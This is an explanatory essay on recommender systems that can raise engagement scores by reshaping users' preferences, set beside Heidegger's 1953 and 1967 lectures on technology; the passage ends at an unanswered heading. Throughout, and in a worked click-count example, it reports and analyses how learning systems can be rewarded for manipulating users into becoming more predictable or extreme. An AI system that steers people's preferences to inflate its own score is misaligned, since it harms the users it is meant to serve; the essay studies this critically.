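# Optimisers that reshape human preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and whether Heidegger predicted them

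## How changing a person can raise a system's score

An optimiser is any process that selects actions or programs because they score higher on a fixed measure. When that measure depends on people's responses, such as clicks on a news feed or ratings of a chatbot's answers, an optimiser can score higher by serving people better. It can also score higher if people become easier to serve. Over roughly the past decade, computer scientists have described this possibility mathematically, produced it in simulations and looked for it on real platforms. Most of their work concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or articles each user sees.

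A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast sets off activity that alters the outcome. Similarly, if a recommender system predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction true.

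### Scores, policies and horizons

Most large feeds rank items by predicted engagement. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Narayanan explains that companies may care about revenue, or about people coming back next month, but nobody has a good way to connect a single feed item to those outcomes. Companies settle for engagement because they can immediately record whether a user clicked, watched or commented. They predict and combine these actions in different ways. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, but this led to widespread clickbait thumbnails, and it switched to expected watch time. The code that X, formerly Twitter, publishes for its For You feed combines the predicted probabilities of several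 kinds of engagement into one weighted score.

A preference, as distinct from engagement, is what a person would choose or value among the options on offer. The mathematical models represent it as a set of numbers that determines how likely each choice is. The software has direct access only to the choices, not to those numbers.

To study what happens over many choices, researchers usually use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies it to a media feed. At each step the system is in a *state*, mainly a record of how the user has responded to recent recommendations. It takes an *action* by showing an item or a bundle of items, then receives a *reward*, a number that usually comes from clicks or likes. A *policy* is the rule that picks the next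 action based on what has happened so far. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put this more plainly on a World Economic Forum podcast. To the software, he said, a person is a click history, perhaps the last thousand items with a yes or no against each, and the policy uses that history to pick the next item.

How far ahead the policy counts makes a great deal of difference. The usual formula adds up the rewards with shrinking weights,

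$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the present step counts, and the system is *myopic*. With γ close to 1 rewards far in the future count almost as much as the next click, and the system is *long-horizon*.

Recommender systems have traditionally been myopic, according to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, but companies increasingly optimise for long-term engagement. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a policy trained on cumulative reward, which raised engagement in a live test on a video streaming platform. At Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, report that the field's objectives have shifted from short-term actions towards long-term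 engagement and retention, but that reinforcement learning remains hard to deploy. It needs a lot of interaction data, it has to choose among an enormous number of items, and a reward designed for the home feed may not suit search. In practice, systems often optimise over a period between one step and many months, as in the Pinterest method, which credits a recommendation with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the same session.

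If they could, Pinterest's engineers would directly optimise a score that is 1 when a user returns and stays active within a set period and 0 otherwise. The score is the same whether the user came back because the service was good or because it had changed what the user likes.

### Three ways to raise a score

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a neat way of locating the problem. Let φ be the model a platform runs today and θ a model that might replace it. Write D(φ) for the data people generate while φ is running and D(θ) for the data they would generate under θ. Risk is the model's average error on a body of data. The error the platform will end up with is then

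$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

The term before the bracket measures how well the new model fits people as they are now. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call making this term small *learning*. The bracket measures how much the error changes because people react to the new model, and pushing it below zero is *steering*. The equation shows that learning and steering can both improve a score taken after deployment, but it is a tautology, so it can't show whether steering happens. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) add in *Performative Power* that the same distinction holds for any objective, including clicks and revenue.

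Steering in this sense covers two different events, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their term *auto-induced distributional shift* means any change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The change may be in who uses the service or in what a given user is interested in. Counting learning, a system therefore has three ways to raise its score.

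Suppose a feed's average click rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Here are three histories that would produce the figure:

- The users always had a topic that they would click 60% of the time, and the system has now found it.
- Half the users clicked at a rate of 0.2 and half at 0.6, and the less interested half has left. Nobody's taste has moved.
- The same users are still there, looking at the same topic, and they now click it at 0.6 where they used to click it at 0.4.

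These cases look the same on a dashboard that shows only averages. Total clicks would reveal the departures. When 100 users who produce 40 clicks a round become 50 users who produce 30, the total falls even though the average rises from 0.4 to 0.6 clicks per user. A score based on averages can therefore reward driving people away, while a score based on totals penalises it unless users who are easier to satisfy replace them. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory material attracts people with extreme views and alienates moderates. This change in audience may register as an improvement in the recommender's performance.

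The other two histories, better service and changed users, both yield 60 clicks, so we can't tell them apart from the total. To do that, we have to know what the users would have clicked if the system had treated them differently, which is the hard part of nearly all the empirical work on this subject.

Steering also interferes with learning. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's effects on its existing users from its effects on everyone who might become a user, and proves limits on how well conclusions about one group carry over to the other. In the worst case, existing users change to fit the model's predictions while the wider population changes to contradict them, so the platform's own data make the model look more accurate than it is.

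### A worked example

Suppose a user clicks on topic A with probability 0.4 and on topic B with probability 0.1, and that five rounds of topic B provoke a stronger attachment to A, raising the click rate on A to 0.6 from then on. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the same starting probabilities for a simulated partisan, 0.4 for articles from the partisan's own side and 0.1 for articles from the opposing side, and their sessions also last 30 rounds. The five rounds and the rise to 0.6 are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

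Honest service means showing A every time, which earns 0.4*n* clicks on average over *n* rounds. Steering means showing B five times and A thereafter, which earns

$$5 \times 0.1 + 0.6(n - 5) = 0.6n - 2.5.$$

Each round of B yields 0.3 fewer clicks than honest service, a loss of 1.5 over the five rounds. Each later round yields 0.2 more, so steering makes up the loss in another 7.5 rounds and overtakes honest service after 12.5 rounds in total. Over 30 rounds, steering gets 15.5 clicks and honest service gets 12.

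A myopic system never steers here, because in every round it compares 0.4 with 0.1 and shows A. A system that counts clicks over ten rounds doesn't steer either, because steering would get it 3.5 clicks instead of 4. If the rounds go on indefinitely and the system discounts later clicks, steering scores higher only when γ⁵ is greater than 0.6, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.90.

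The size of the effect on the user matters as much as the horizon. Over 30 rounds, five rounds of B increase total clicks only if they raise the later click rate on A above 0.46. If the effect is weaker, a click maximiser does best by serving the user's existing preferences. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in general, a firm's *performative power* limits how much it can gain by steering its participants. They define this power as the largest average change the firm could cause in its participants through any action available to it. In their model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition reduces it.

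Nobody has to program the manipulation in the example, and the software needs no concept of a preference. A learner that tries both sequences often enough and adds up the clicks will measure a higher total for the one beginning with B. That total doesn't include any objection from the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would count as performing well as long as the person stayed engaged.

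Krueger and colleagues distinguish what a score rewards from what a system does. An incentive is *present* when a behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. Over 30 rounds, the incentive to show topic B is present whatever software the platform runs. It is hidden from a learner that is truly myopic and revealed to one that counts all 30 rounds. Even the long-horizon learner may fail to pursue it, perhaps because it has too little data to learn that clicks recover later. If a study finds no steering, the incentive may be hidden, or it may be revealed but not pursued, and these cases are not equally reassuring.

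Myopia protects users less than it appears to in the example. A myopic system won't give up clicks now to change the user for later gain, but it may still change the user by accident. If showing A had itself strengthened the user's taste for A, the myopic system would have shown A every round and shifted the user's preferences without giving up any clicks.

### Easier to satisfy, more predictable, more extreme

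Becoming easier to satisfy, more predictable and more extreme are separate changes in a user, though discussions of this problem often conflate them. A system's score may rise with one of these changes and be unaffected by the others.

A change in a user's behaviour can make them easier to predict without making them more satisfied. If a user clicks any given item with probability 0.5, no forecast of the next click can be right more than half the time. If the rate falls to 0.1, a system that always predicts "no click" is right 90% of the time. A system that always predicts "click" is just as accurate if the rate rises to 0.9.

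| Chance of a click | Accuracy of the best prediction | Clicks per 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90 |

A system scored on the accuracy of its predictions gains as much from boring the user as from captivating them, whereas a system that maximises clicks scores badly when the user is bored.

A recommender can get more clicks from a more predictable user because it chooses what to show. Suppose one person would click any of 100 items with probability 0.5, while another would click ten of them with probability 0.9 and the other ninety with probability 0.1. The second person is less interested in the catalogue overall, with an average click probability of 0.18, but the system can show only the ten favourites and average 0.9 clicks a round, compared with 0.5 for the first person. Predictability helps a click maximiser when the user reliably wants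 something the platform has in stock.

Preferences can also be easy to satisfy for reasons unrelated to prediction. Carroll and colleagues mention that some tastes have more content available than others. It is easier to keep a user watching if they take up a subject with a thousand new videos a day than if they are devoted to one with two a year. Carroll and colleagues also mention that a strong taste for one kind of content can produce more engagement than a weak one.

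Extremity is measured on a scale separate from the score, such as the left-right scale in politics. A person who reliably clicks every article about gardening is predictable and easy to satisfy, but not extreme in any worrying sense. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the centrist user starts with a click rate of 0.4 on centrist articles, the same rate that strong partisans have on articles from their own side, so extremity initially adds nothing to the score. It raises a score only if people with extreme views click more, or more reliably. That is either an empirical claim about people or an assumption the modeller has built in, and it needs its own evidence.

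The main technical cases don't all use the same score. Russell's argument that optimising for click-through makes people more predictable concerns a system rewarded for clicks, as does Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Krueger and colleagues score their simulated news recommender on how accurately it predicts what users will click, so its score could rise without anyone enjoying the news more. Carroll and colleagues use engagement, which they model as the match between an item and the user's current preferences. Evidence that a system made users more predictable in one of these settings doesn't necessarily show that doing so would raise the score in another.

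The German philosopher Martin Heidegger lectured on modern technology in 1953 and 1967. He thought that under it everything comes to appear as standing-reserve, or stock on call for further use. Did he predict that systems built to satisfy people would reshape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, or did he describe something that only resembles this?

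## Heidegger on opinion available on demand

Heidegger's best-known account of technology is a lecture he gave in Munich on 18 November 1953 and published the next year. In one sentence of it, he describes public opinion as something the press makes available on demand. The lecture reworks material from December 1949, when, according to Babich's *Constellating Technology*, he gave four lectures in one day to businessmen at the Club of Bremen. He returned to the subject of technology in a lecture in Athens in 1967, after reading about feedback and automatic control. In both the Munich and Athens lectures he comes close to describing a process that reshapes people, though the process isn't the same in each.

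### The power station on the Rhine

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger grants that the common definition of technology, as a means to an end and a human activity, is correct even for a jet aircraft or a radar station. But he objects that it leaves open only the question of how to handle the means properly, and so encourages people to think that they need only master technology. He asks instead what things count as for people who live with modern technology. He calls this a way of *revealing*, in which a river, a forest or a person shows up as one kind of thing rather than another.

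A craftsman also reveals things. A silversmith who makes a chalice for a religious rite brings into view something that wasn't there before, guided by the silver, the shape and the rite. Heidegger calls this bringing-forth. Modern technology reveals by *challenging-forth*, which means demanding that nature supply energy for people to extract and store. Heidegger argues that a windmill doesn't do this, because its sails turn when the wind blows and it stores nothing. The contrast is less clean than he makes it, since millers held back water in millponds long before power stations existed, but his account of modern industry doesn't depend on the windmill.

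His main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The current drives turbines to generate electricity, which cables carry to wherever somebody wants it. The old wooden bridge also stood in the river for hundreds of years, but it joined the banks and left the river as it was. The power plant reverses this relation, and Heidegger writes that the river "is dammed up into the power plant". The Rhine is now a supplier of water power because that is what the plant needs. To the objection that it is still a river in a landscape, he answers that it may still be one, but only as something the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups.

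The dam in this example physically alters the river, and the engineers' way of counting the river alters what it is to them. Heidegger cares mainly about the counting. He would presumably say the same of an undammed stretch of water that a planner had already entered on a map as so many megawatts. This matters for what he later says about people, because a person can count as stock without having changed.

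Heidegger uses *standing-reserve* to mean something that counts only as stock on call. The simplest case is coal in a stockpile, which is kept there to supply heat, which makes steam, which keeps a factory running. In Heidegger's view, an airliner on a runway is also standing-reserve, even though it looks like an ordinary object, because every part of it has to be ready for take-off. Under this arrangement, he says, people unlock energy, transform it, store it, distribute it and switch it about. At each step they push for "the maximum yield at the minimum expense", and they put more and more effort into regulating the process and securing the supply.

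*Enframing* (in German, *Gestell*) is Heidegger's term for the way of seeing in which everything shows up as standing-reserve. In ordinary German, *Gestell* means a rack, a frame or a skeleton. Babich points out that the related word *Gestellung* means a muster of army conscripts, and that translators have also rendered *Gestell* as "positionality" and "set-up". Heidegger insists that enframing is "nothing technological". Pistons, rods and power stations belong to technology, and the people who build them are responding to enframing, which they did not bring about.

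Heidegger even holds that enframing was at work before machine technology existed. Physicists in the seventeenth century already treated nature as a set of forces calculable in advance, and physics can never give up the requirement that nature remain orderable as "a system of information". He concedes that exact science came long before machine technology, but replies that the chronology misses the truth of the matter. This makes his claim very hard to test, since he has ruled out in advance the dates a historian would cite against it.

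### From timber to opinion

After describing rivers and aircraft, Heidegger asks who does this ordering. People do, but they don't control how things show up for them. They are themselves under pressure to exploit nature, so he asks whether they don't belong to the standing-reserve even more fundamentally than nature does. As evidence, he cites the then-current talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's "supply of patients".

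Then he turns to a forester, who measures felled timber and to all appearances walks the same woodland path as his grandfather did. Today the profits of the lumber industry govern his work, "whether he knows it or not". The chain runs on from there:

- The industry wants his timber as cellulose, the fibre from which mills make paper, and for that purpose one tree will do about as well as another.
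- It wants the cellulose because there is a need for paper.
- The paper goes to newspapers and illustrated magazines.
- The newspapers and magazines get the public to swallow what they print, so that "a set configuration of opinion becomes available on demand".

As far as the printing press, the chain consists of orders sent back towards the forest and wood delivered in return, and nobody has to change their mind about anything. The forester may love the woods exactly as his grandfather did and still be part of the supply of cellulose. The chain affects what people think only when the newspapers reach their readers, who come to hold opinions they would not otherwise have held, or hold their existing opinions more firmly.

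An opinion on call is like the coal in the stockpile, ready for whoever needs it. Being on call is different from being easier to satisfy, more predictable or more extreme. It overlaps with being predictable, because nobody can rely on a stock that may not be there, but it doesn't require satisfaction. A public that can be counted on to resent a neighbouring country is on call even though nobody has pleased it.

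Still, readers who swallow whatever the newspapers print are easy to supply, so a generous interpreter could find in the passage the idea that the press makes its readers easier to satisfy. But Heidegger doesn't say that readers who have learnt to swallow print then buy more of it. If they did, the chain would become a loop, because the need for paper would rise, the forester would measure more timber, and the press would profit from having changed its readers. Heidegger also doesn't say whether an advertiser, a party or a government calls on the opinion, or what they use it for. He names no newspaper, doesn't compare readers with people who don't read, and gives no other evidence that the press has this power over its readers.

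### Why people are never mere stock

Heidegger writes that man "never is transformed into mere standing-reserve", or stock, because man takes part in the ordering, which coal and the Rhine don't do. Popular accounts tend to stop one sentence earlier, at the forester, and conclude that technology does turn people into stock. The forester takes orders from the lumber industry, but he also measures trees, turning them into quantities for other people to order. Without people doing this kind of work, nothing would show up as stock, since something is stock only for someone who can call on it.

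Later in the lecture he seems to take this back. He warns that when things concern man only as standing-reserve, and man is "nothing but the orderer of the standing-reserve", man comes to the brink of a fall, the point where "he himself will have to be taken as standing-reserve". Meanwhile people think of themselves as lords of the earth. They believe they have made everything they meet, and so that they meet only themselves wherever they go. Heidegger thinks that in fact people today nowhere encounter what they really are.

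The denial and the warning are consistent if the denial is about what people are and the warning is about how they will come to regard themselves and each other. The danger even arises from people's own role, because someone who only orders everything as stock has no other way to classify himself. A hospital planner who thinks of beds, drugs and patients as supplies will sooner or later think of nurses that way, and then of planners. But a planner who does so is still planning, so this description of planners is false. On this reading, people at the brink are mistaken about themselves. The mistake may have terrible consequences for how they treat one another, but it can't turn them into stock.

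Vaughan, in *Heidegger's Late Address on Art*, instead describes the users of technology as part of the resources available for ordering. Sanguineti (2026), in *Heidegger ante la era de la cibernética (inteligencia artificial)*, writes that enframing includes the human being as a manipulable object. Both can cite Heidegger's remark about human resources. But read without the sentence that follows his forester example, their descriptions suggest that the transformation of people into resources is already complete, and Heidegger says that it never is.

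Heidegger also denies that any of this is inevitable. He says enframing sets people on a path but is "never a fate that compels", and he rejects both blindly pushing on with technology and cursing it as the work of the devil.

### Feedback and the disruptive factor

Most of Heidegger's examples in 1953 concern energy. During the 1960s, as Sanguineti shows, he turned to information, particularly cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. On 23 September 1966 he gave an interview to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, which published it only after his death in 1976. He said that philosophy was dissolving into separate sciences such as psychology, logic and political science, and that cybernetics was taking its place.

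Heidegger meant that cybernetics had taken over philosophy's role of unifying the sciences, not that engineers had started to answer philosophical questions. Polt (2015), in *A Heideggerian Critique of Cyberbeing*, explains that cybernetics could coordinate all the sciences because it offered a single way to organise knowledge and steer objects. According to Vaughan, the interviewer also pointed out that power plants were being built and that people in industrial countries lived better than before, and asked what was missing. Heidegger replied that everything was functioning, and that this was the uncanny thing.

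Heidegger explained the role of cybernetics at more length on 4 April 1967, at the Academy of Sciences and Arts in Athens. In the lecture, translated into Slovene as *Poreklo umetnosti in določitev mišljenja*, he begins with the goddess Athena and asks what art can still be in a scientific age. To answer, he takes up Nietzsche's remark that the nineteenth century had seen the victory of scientific method over science. He understands method here as a decision, made before any research begins, that only what researchers can calculate and check by experiment will count as real.

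Cybernetics carries this victory to its extreme. It treats every calculable process as steering. One process steers another by sending it information, and when the second sends information back, the two form a feedback loop. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on, and the rise in temperature then causes it to turn the heating off. From this point of view the difference between living things and automatic machines disappears, because both are circuits through which information flows. This sense of steering is broader than Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *steering*, since it covers any control by message, whether or not anyone scores the result.

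In the widest loop, people act on the world and receive information about the changes they have made. Vaughan takes this to mean that the information then changes humanity too. Heidegger's own example is genetics. Biochemists had discovered what he calls the programme of development in the germ cell, and were confident that science would one day produce and breed human beings by technical means. He quotes an unnamed American researcher as saying that man will be the only animal able to steer its own evolution. So when he speaks in 1967 of science remaking people, he is thinking of genes, and he does not return to the newspapers he discussed in the earlier lecture.

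Heidegger says cyberneticians have to admit that they cannot yet steer human existence completely, so for the time being man counts as what Polt translates as a "disruptive factor", because of people's seemingly free planning and acting. Heidegger puts the phrase in quotation marks without saying whose it is. Sanguineti finds the same idea in a lecture from 1965, where Heidegger adds that cyberneticians can be sure of their subject because people have begun to think of human freedom as something planned, and therefore controllable. In his seminars at Zollikon in Switzerland, he said that consciousness had already come to count as a disturbing factor.

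Heidegger saw futurology, then a new discipline that tried to study the future scientifically, as an attempt to plan the disruption away. Futurologists calculate information about what awaits people and treat people as plannable. Heidegger objects that they work out the whole content of this future from the present and for the present, so it is only the present prolonged. Polt reports that Heidegger discussed the point in letters with the political theorist Hannah Arendt and agreed with her that such calculation abolishes the genuine future, which comes toward people rather than from them. In Polt's translation, the human being remains enclosed in a sphere of possibilities "computed by and for him".

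Heidegger's words "by and for" refer to industrial society as a whole, which has made itself the measure of everything and lives confined among its own products. A commercial platform is different because one party computes the possibilities and another lives with them.

Enclosure also differs from preference shift. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of a hundred films, so an observer guesses the choice correctly 1% of the time. If somebody removes all but two of the films, the observer will be right half the time, though the person's tastes haven't changed. Everything Heidegger says about enclosed possibilities could be true even if nobody's preferences had changed.

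He does suggest one reason why people might not notice the enclosure. He says that science owes its authority to the victory of its method, and that the method justifies itself by the effectiveness of the research it directs. People accept this as sufficient proof. A company is in a similar position when it judges its recommender by the clicks of users the recommender has already influenced.

### Five propositions

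Heidegger did not write hypotheses, and any attempt to extract them loses something. But the two lectures do commit him to at least five claims that are plain enough to hold up against the technical cases:

1. People count as stock.
2. The media arrange opinion in advance, so that it is on call.
3. Unpredictability counts as a disturbance.
4. Nobody directs the process.
5. People take part in the process and so are never mere stock.

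The claim that people count as stock is easy to satisfy. A payroll satisfies it, and so does a hospital's list of free beds. A recommender system also fits it well, because it treats a user as a record of past clicks, but this doesn't show whether the system changes anyone.

The claim about opinion needs much stronger evidence because it is the only one of the five that requires a change in what people think. To support it, someone would have to show that what people read or watched had changed their opinions, and that somebody could then draw on the result.

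Heidegger's claim that unpredictability counts as a disturbance describes a point of view. A system that scores itself on the accuracy of its predictions fits this claim by design, because every surprise lowers its score. But the system can reduce surprise by gathering more data about people, offering them fewer options or changing what they want, and Heidegger's claim is compatible with all three.

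"Nobody directs the process" could mean that no person or company planned the outcome, as when software happens to develop a way of changing its users that nobody asked for. Heidegger means something stronger. In *Four Seminars*, the record of seminars he held between 1966 and 1973, enframing is "in no way the product of human machination" but belongs to the history of being itself. No experiment on a news feed could confirm or refute that. Even the weaker claim fits the forester only in part, since the owners of the lumber industry pursue profit on purpose.

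The forester takes part by measuring, and the obvious counterpart is the user's clicking, which supplies the system's data. Users who don't know that their clicks are recorded can still be taking part, since the forester needn't know that his measurements serve the illustrated magazines. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that the forester orders trees, while users who click on a video mainly supply information about themselves. Perhaps the engineers who choose what to count are closer to the people Heidegger had in mind.

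### An objective, a learner and a gain

Neither lecture contains an objective in the computer scientist's sense of a fixed measure that the process as a whole tends to increase. The phrase about maximum yield and minimum expense comes nearest, and the lumber industry has its profits, but these are the aims of particular industries. When Heidegger reaches public opinion, he names no quantity that anyone is trying to raise. In the Athens lecture, he describes a feedback loop that joins people and the world but gives it no target equivalent to a thermostat's temperature setting. Vaughan supplies one for him, saying that technology mobilises everything to increase the power of the technological system. But without some way to measure that power, we couldn't say whether changing people had increased it.

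There is no learner either. A learner changes its rule according to how earlier attempts turned out. A thermostat responds to feedback but doesn't learn, because its rule stays the same. Sanguineti records that in a 1962 lecture Heidegger quoted Wiener's definition of learning as a form of feedback in which past experience modifies behaviour. Heidegger used it as an example of how technology leads people to misunderstand themselves and their language, and did not ask what a machine that learned in this way might do.

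Wiener warned that a machine which learns from experience is in no way bound to make the decisions people would have made, or even ones they would accept. He compared the problem to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a charm grants a family's wishes literally and brings them disaster. His warning is much closer to the concern of the later technical papers than anything in Heidegger's Munich or Athens lectures, and it was in a book Heidegger had read.

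Heidegger also never explains what the process gains by changing people. His press gets readers to swallow what it prints, but he doesn't say what it would lose if they refused. In the worked example of the user with two topics, we could calculate when steering the user benefits the optimiser, but Heidegger's account gives us no way to do this. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the philosopher Günther Anders, both writing in the 1950s, had more to say about why producers would want to shape their customers' wants.

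Heidegger's futurologists benefit when people stop disrupting the plan, because those people are easier to calculate. But they could get the same result by understanding people better, without changing them. Heidegger treats predicting what people will do and arranging it as one activity, so if people did become calculable, we couldn't tell from his account whether someone had understood them or altered them.

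## Russell's argument that click-through makes people more predictable

Heidegger describes a press that changes its readers, but he never says what it gains by doing so. In Stuart Russell's argument about social media, the gain is clicks, and software learns how to get more of them. Russell (2019) makes the argument in one paragraph of the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, as an example of what even simple software can do with the wrong objective. He argues that the better way for a system to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to take the expected approach of showing people what they already like clicking on.

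Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The algorithm selects items so as to maximise clicks.
2. It can get more clicks from a more predictable user, by showing items that this user is likely to click on.
3. People with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on.
4. What the algorithm shows people can change their minds.
5. The algorithm learns to make whatever changes in its environment raise its reward, and its environment includes the user's mind.

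If all five hold, the algorithm will learn to make people more predictable, and it can do this by making their politics more extreme. Russell also blames such algorithms for a revival of fascism and a breakdown of the social contract that democracies rest on, and thinks they could yet end the European Union and NATO. The argument about incentives could be sound even if social media had never swung an election, and social media could have damaged democracies in some other way, for instance by helping extremists find each other.

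### Clicks and predictable users

The first premise was already a simplification in 2019, since YouTube had stopped ranking videos by click-through rate seven years earlier. But the argument works just as well with watch time or any other response, and feeds still choose posts by predicting what each user will engage with, as Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) explains. Some platforms also use other measures. Around 2015, Facebook began asking users what they thought of particular posts, and built models to demote posts that people disliked even if they were likely to click on them. This helps with clickbait but doesn't rule out steering, because people whose tastes have changed may give better survey answers too.

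A bored user who never clicks is easy to forecast too, but by "predictable" Russell means predictable in *which* items a person will click on. In that sense the second premise is sound, and it can hold even if the user's enthusiasm stays the same. Suppose someone is in the mood for one of five topics each day. They click on items about that topic with probability 0.8 and on anything else with probability 0.1. If the topic varies at random and the system can't guess it, each item it shows earns on average

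$$\frac{0.8 + 4 \times 0.1}{5} = 0.24 \text{ clicks.}$$

If the same person settles on one topic for good, the system soon finds it and gets 0.8 clicks per item. The person doesn't like the day's topic more than before, but the system can now predict what it will be.

The system could get the same gain by guessing better, perhaps from what the person searched for that morning. So the premise shows why predictability would help a click maximiser, but not whether the system will achieve it by changing people or by knowing them better.

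### Are people with extreme views more predictable?

Russell cites no study for the third premise. He only remarks in passing that perhaps there is some category of articles that "die-hard centrists" are likely to click on, but that it's hard to imagine what would be in it. That is a reason to think centrists have no favourite *political* category. A centrist may still click on every article about their football club, and a click on football counts as much as a click on politics.

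To test the premise, researchers could survey people's politics and then compare how accurately one model predicts the clicks of moderates and of people at the extremes. They would need to compare people who use the platform equally heavily, since heavy users are easier to predict simply because they leave more data. Even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't quite show what Russell's argument requires, which is that a given moderate would become more predictable by becoming more extreme. Someone in the middle of changing their mind may be unusually hard to predict.

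Partisans may click on posts because they disagree with them. Researchers studying X found that its For You feeds favoured posts that clashed with users' stated values over posts that matched them. They point to engagement-based ranking as a source of the mismatch, because people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with (Stanford, 2026). Strong partisans may well be predictable, then, if their opponents reliably annoy them. But a platform can profit from this annoyance without changing partisans' values, and it would be odd to call them easier to satisfy.

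### What a system can learn from the next click

An endnote in *Human Compatible* considerably qualifies the fifth premise, which is about learning. Russell writes there that a simple supervised learning algorithm may not have the effect he describes. Such an algorithm is trained on a log of past recommendations to predict accurately which ones users clicked on. The training doesn't take into account how a recommendation affects users later, so it doesn't favour recommendations that change people.

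He makes an exception for supervised learning inside an A/B test, which is common in online marketing. In an A/B test, a company gives two groups of users different versions of its software and keeps the version that does better. In the earlier worked example, five rounds of a less popular topic strengthen a user's taste for the favourite one. A company could test a version A that always shows the favourite against a version B that opens with those five rounds. If it stops the test after ten rounds, it will keep A, but if it waits thirty rounds, it will install B. Version B steers its users, even if nobody at the company has thought about steering and neither version calculates anything about the future.

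The test has to keep each user on the same version throughout. If the company assigned versions afresh at every visit, both versions would get extra clicks from the users B had changed, while any clicks lost in changing them would count against B alone. Somebody also has to come up with version B, if only by accident.

Russell adds in his note that bandit algorithms and reinforcement learning *will* have the effect if they keep track of the user's state, either explicitly or through the history of interactions. That is plausible for long-horizon reinforcement learning, given enough data. It is harder to accept for bandits, which learn by trying options and moving towards those that bring the most reward. A standard bandit credits each action only with the reward that immediately follows. It might learn that users who have sat through five rounds of the less popular topic click more on their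 favourite, but it would give no credit to those earlier rounds, so it would always show the favourite.

A bandit, like any myopic system, can still change people by accident. But a system can learn to give up clicks now in order to change people only if something counts the later clicks. This could be the learner itself, or it could be an outer process that compares learners over a longer period, as in the A/B test and some of the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

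### Noise, existing tastes and information

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but was surprised by the claim that systems were already doing it. Making people more predictable seemed hard, and any gain from it would surely be swamped by noise and by the gain from showing people what they were already likely to click on.

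The worry about noise is justified for a single user but much weaker for a large platform. Suppose steering raises the click rate from 0.40 to 0.41, and a company compares two groups in which each person sees one item. With 1,000 people in each group, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.02, twice the size of the effect. With a million in each group, that difference falls to about 0.0007, so the company can easily detect the effect. Small effects may also add up. In a World Economic Forum (2022) interview, Russell spoke of hundreds of small nudges a day. getAbstract's summary of another of his interviews describes users being steadily shown slightly more extreme content over weeks and months.

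According to the same summary, this is more than an anecdote, because optimising hard for an incomplete objective has been shown mathematically to push the omitted variables to extreme values. But an extreme value of a variable in a model isn't necessarily an extreme political opinion. The result applies to a feed only if the feed can shift its users' politics, which Freitas-Groff doubted.

The worry about existing tastes is more serious. In the online discussion that followed, someone cited stories of partisan news channels transforming people's relatives, and suggested that a recommender that led people to such channels would have much the same effect. A sceptic replied that news channels presumably change people through long exposure. To do the same, a recommender would have to get someone to click on one video after another, and those clicks ought to add far more to its reward than any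 later change in the person's behaviour.

This doesn't rule out steering, because a system can make a large gain and a small one at the same time. The two gains conflict only when the item that would change the user isn't the one the user would click on now. When they are the same item, immediate clicks are enough to account for the system's choice without Russell's explanation.

Another participant pointed to Horizon as an example of a platform with the right kind of learner. Horizon is a reinforcement learning platform that Facebook's engineers described in a 2018 paper and had used for notifications. They trained a deep Q-network, a program that estimates the total future reward of each action, where they might have used a bandit. This participant became noticeably more worried as a result, but cautioned that the system would have an incentive to change preferences only if the features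 it used to describe users were causally connected to their preferences, and that the paper didn't settle whether a myopic bandit would have done just as well. One might add that deciding whether to send someone a notification offers fewer ways of changing them than choosing their next hundred videos.

Freitas-Groff also objected that a recommendation may inform people without changing their preferences. If YouTube introduces someone to an unfamiliar channel, they may predictably watch twenty of its videos. The introduction serves the system's objective, but it may only have told the person about something they would have liked all along. Russell draws nearly the same distinction later in his book. His character Harriet *updates* her preferences when she tries durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and discovers she likes it. Preference *change*, by contrast, doesn't come from evidence about one's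 preferences, and at the extreme it might result from drugs or brain surgery.

One reply was that information and preferences are hard to separate. When people are divided over abortion, for example, it is hard to say whether they differ in information or in preferences. That is a fair point about politics, where people often come to want different things because they believe different things. Russell also blurs the distinction. In his first chapter, algorithms change preferences, but his fourth explains their "insidious effect on political opinions" by their control over information. There, the software tailors messages to a person and observes whether they read them and follow the links. Russell treats these signals as feedback on how well the attempt to influence the person has worked, although someone can read an article and follow every link without being persuaded.

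### Does the system have to intend the change?

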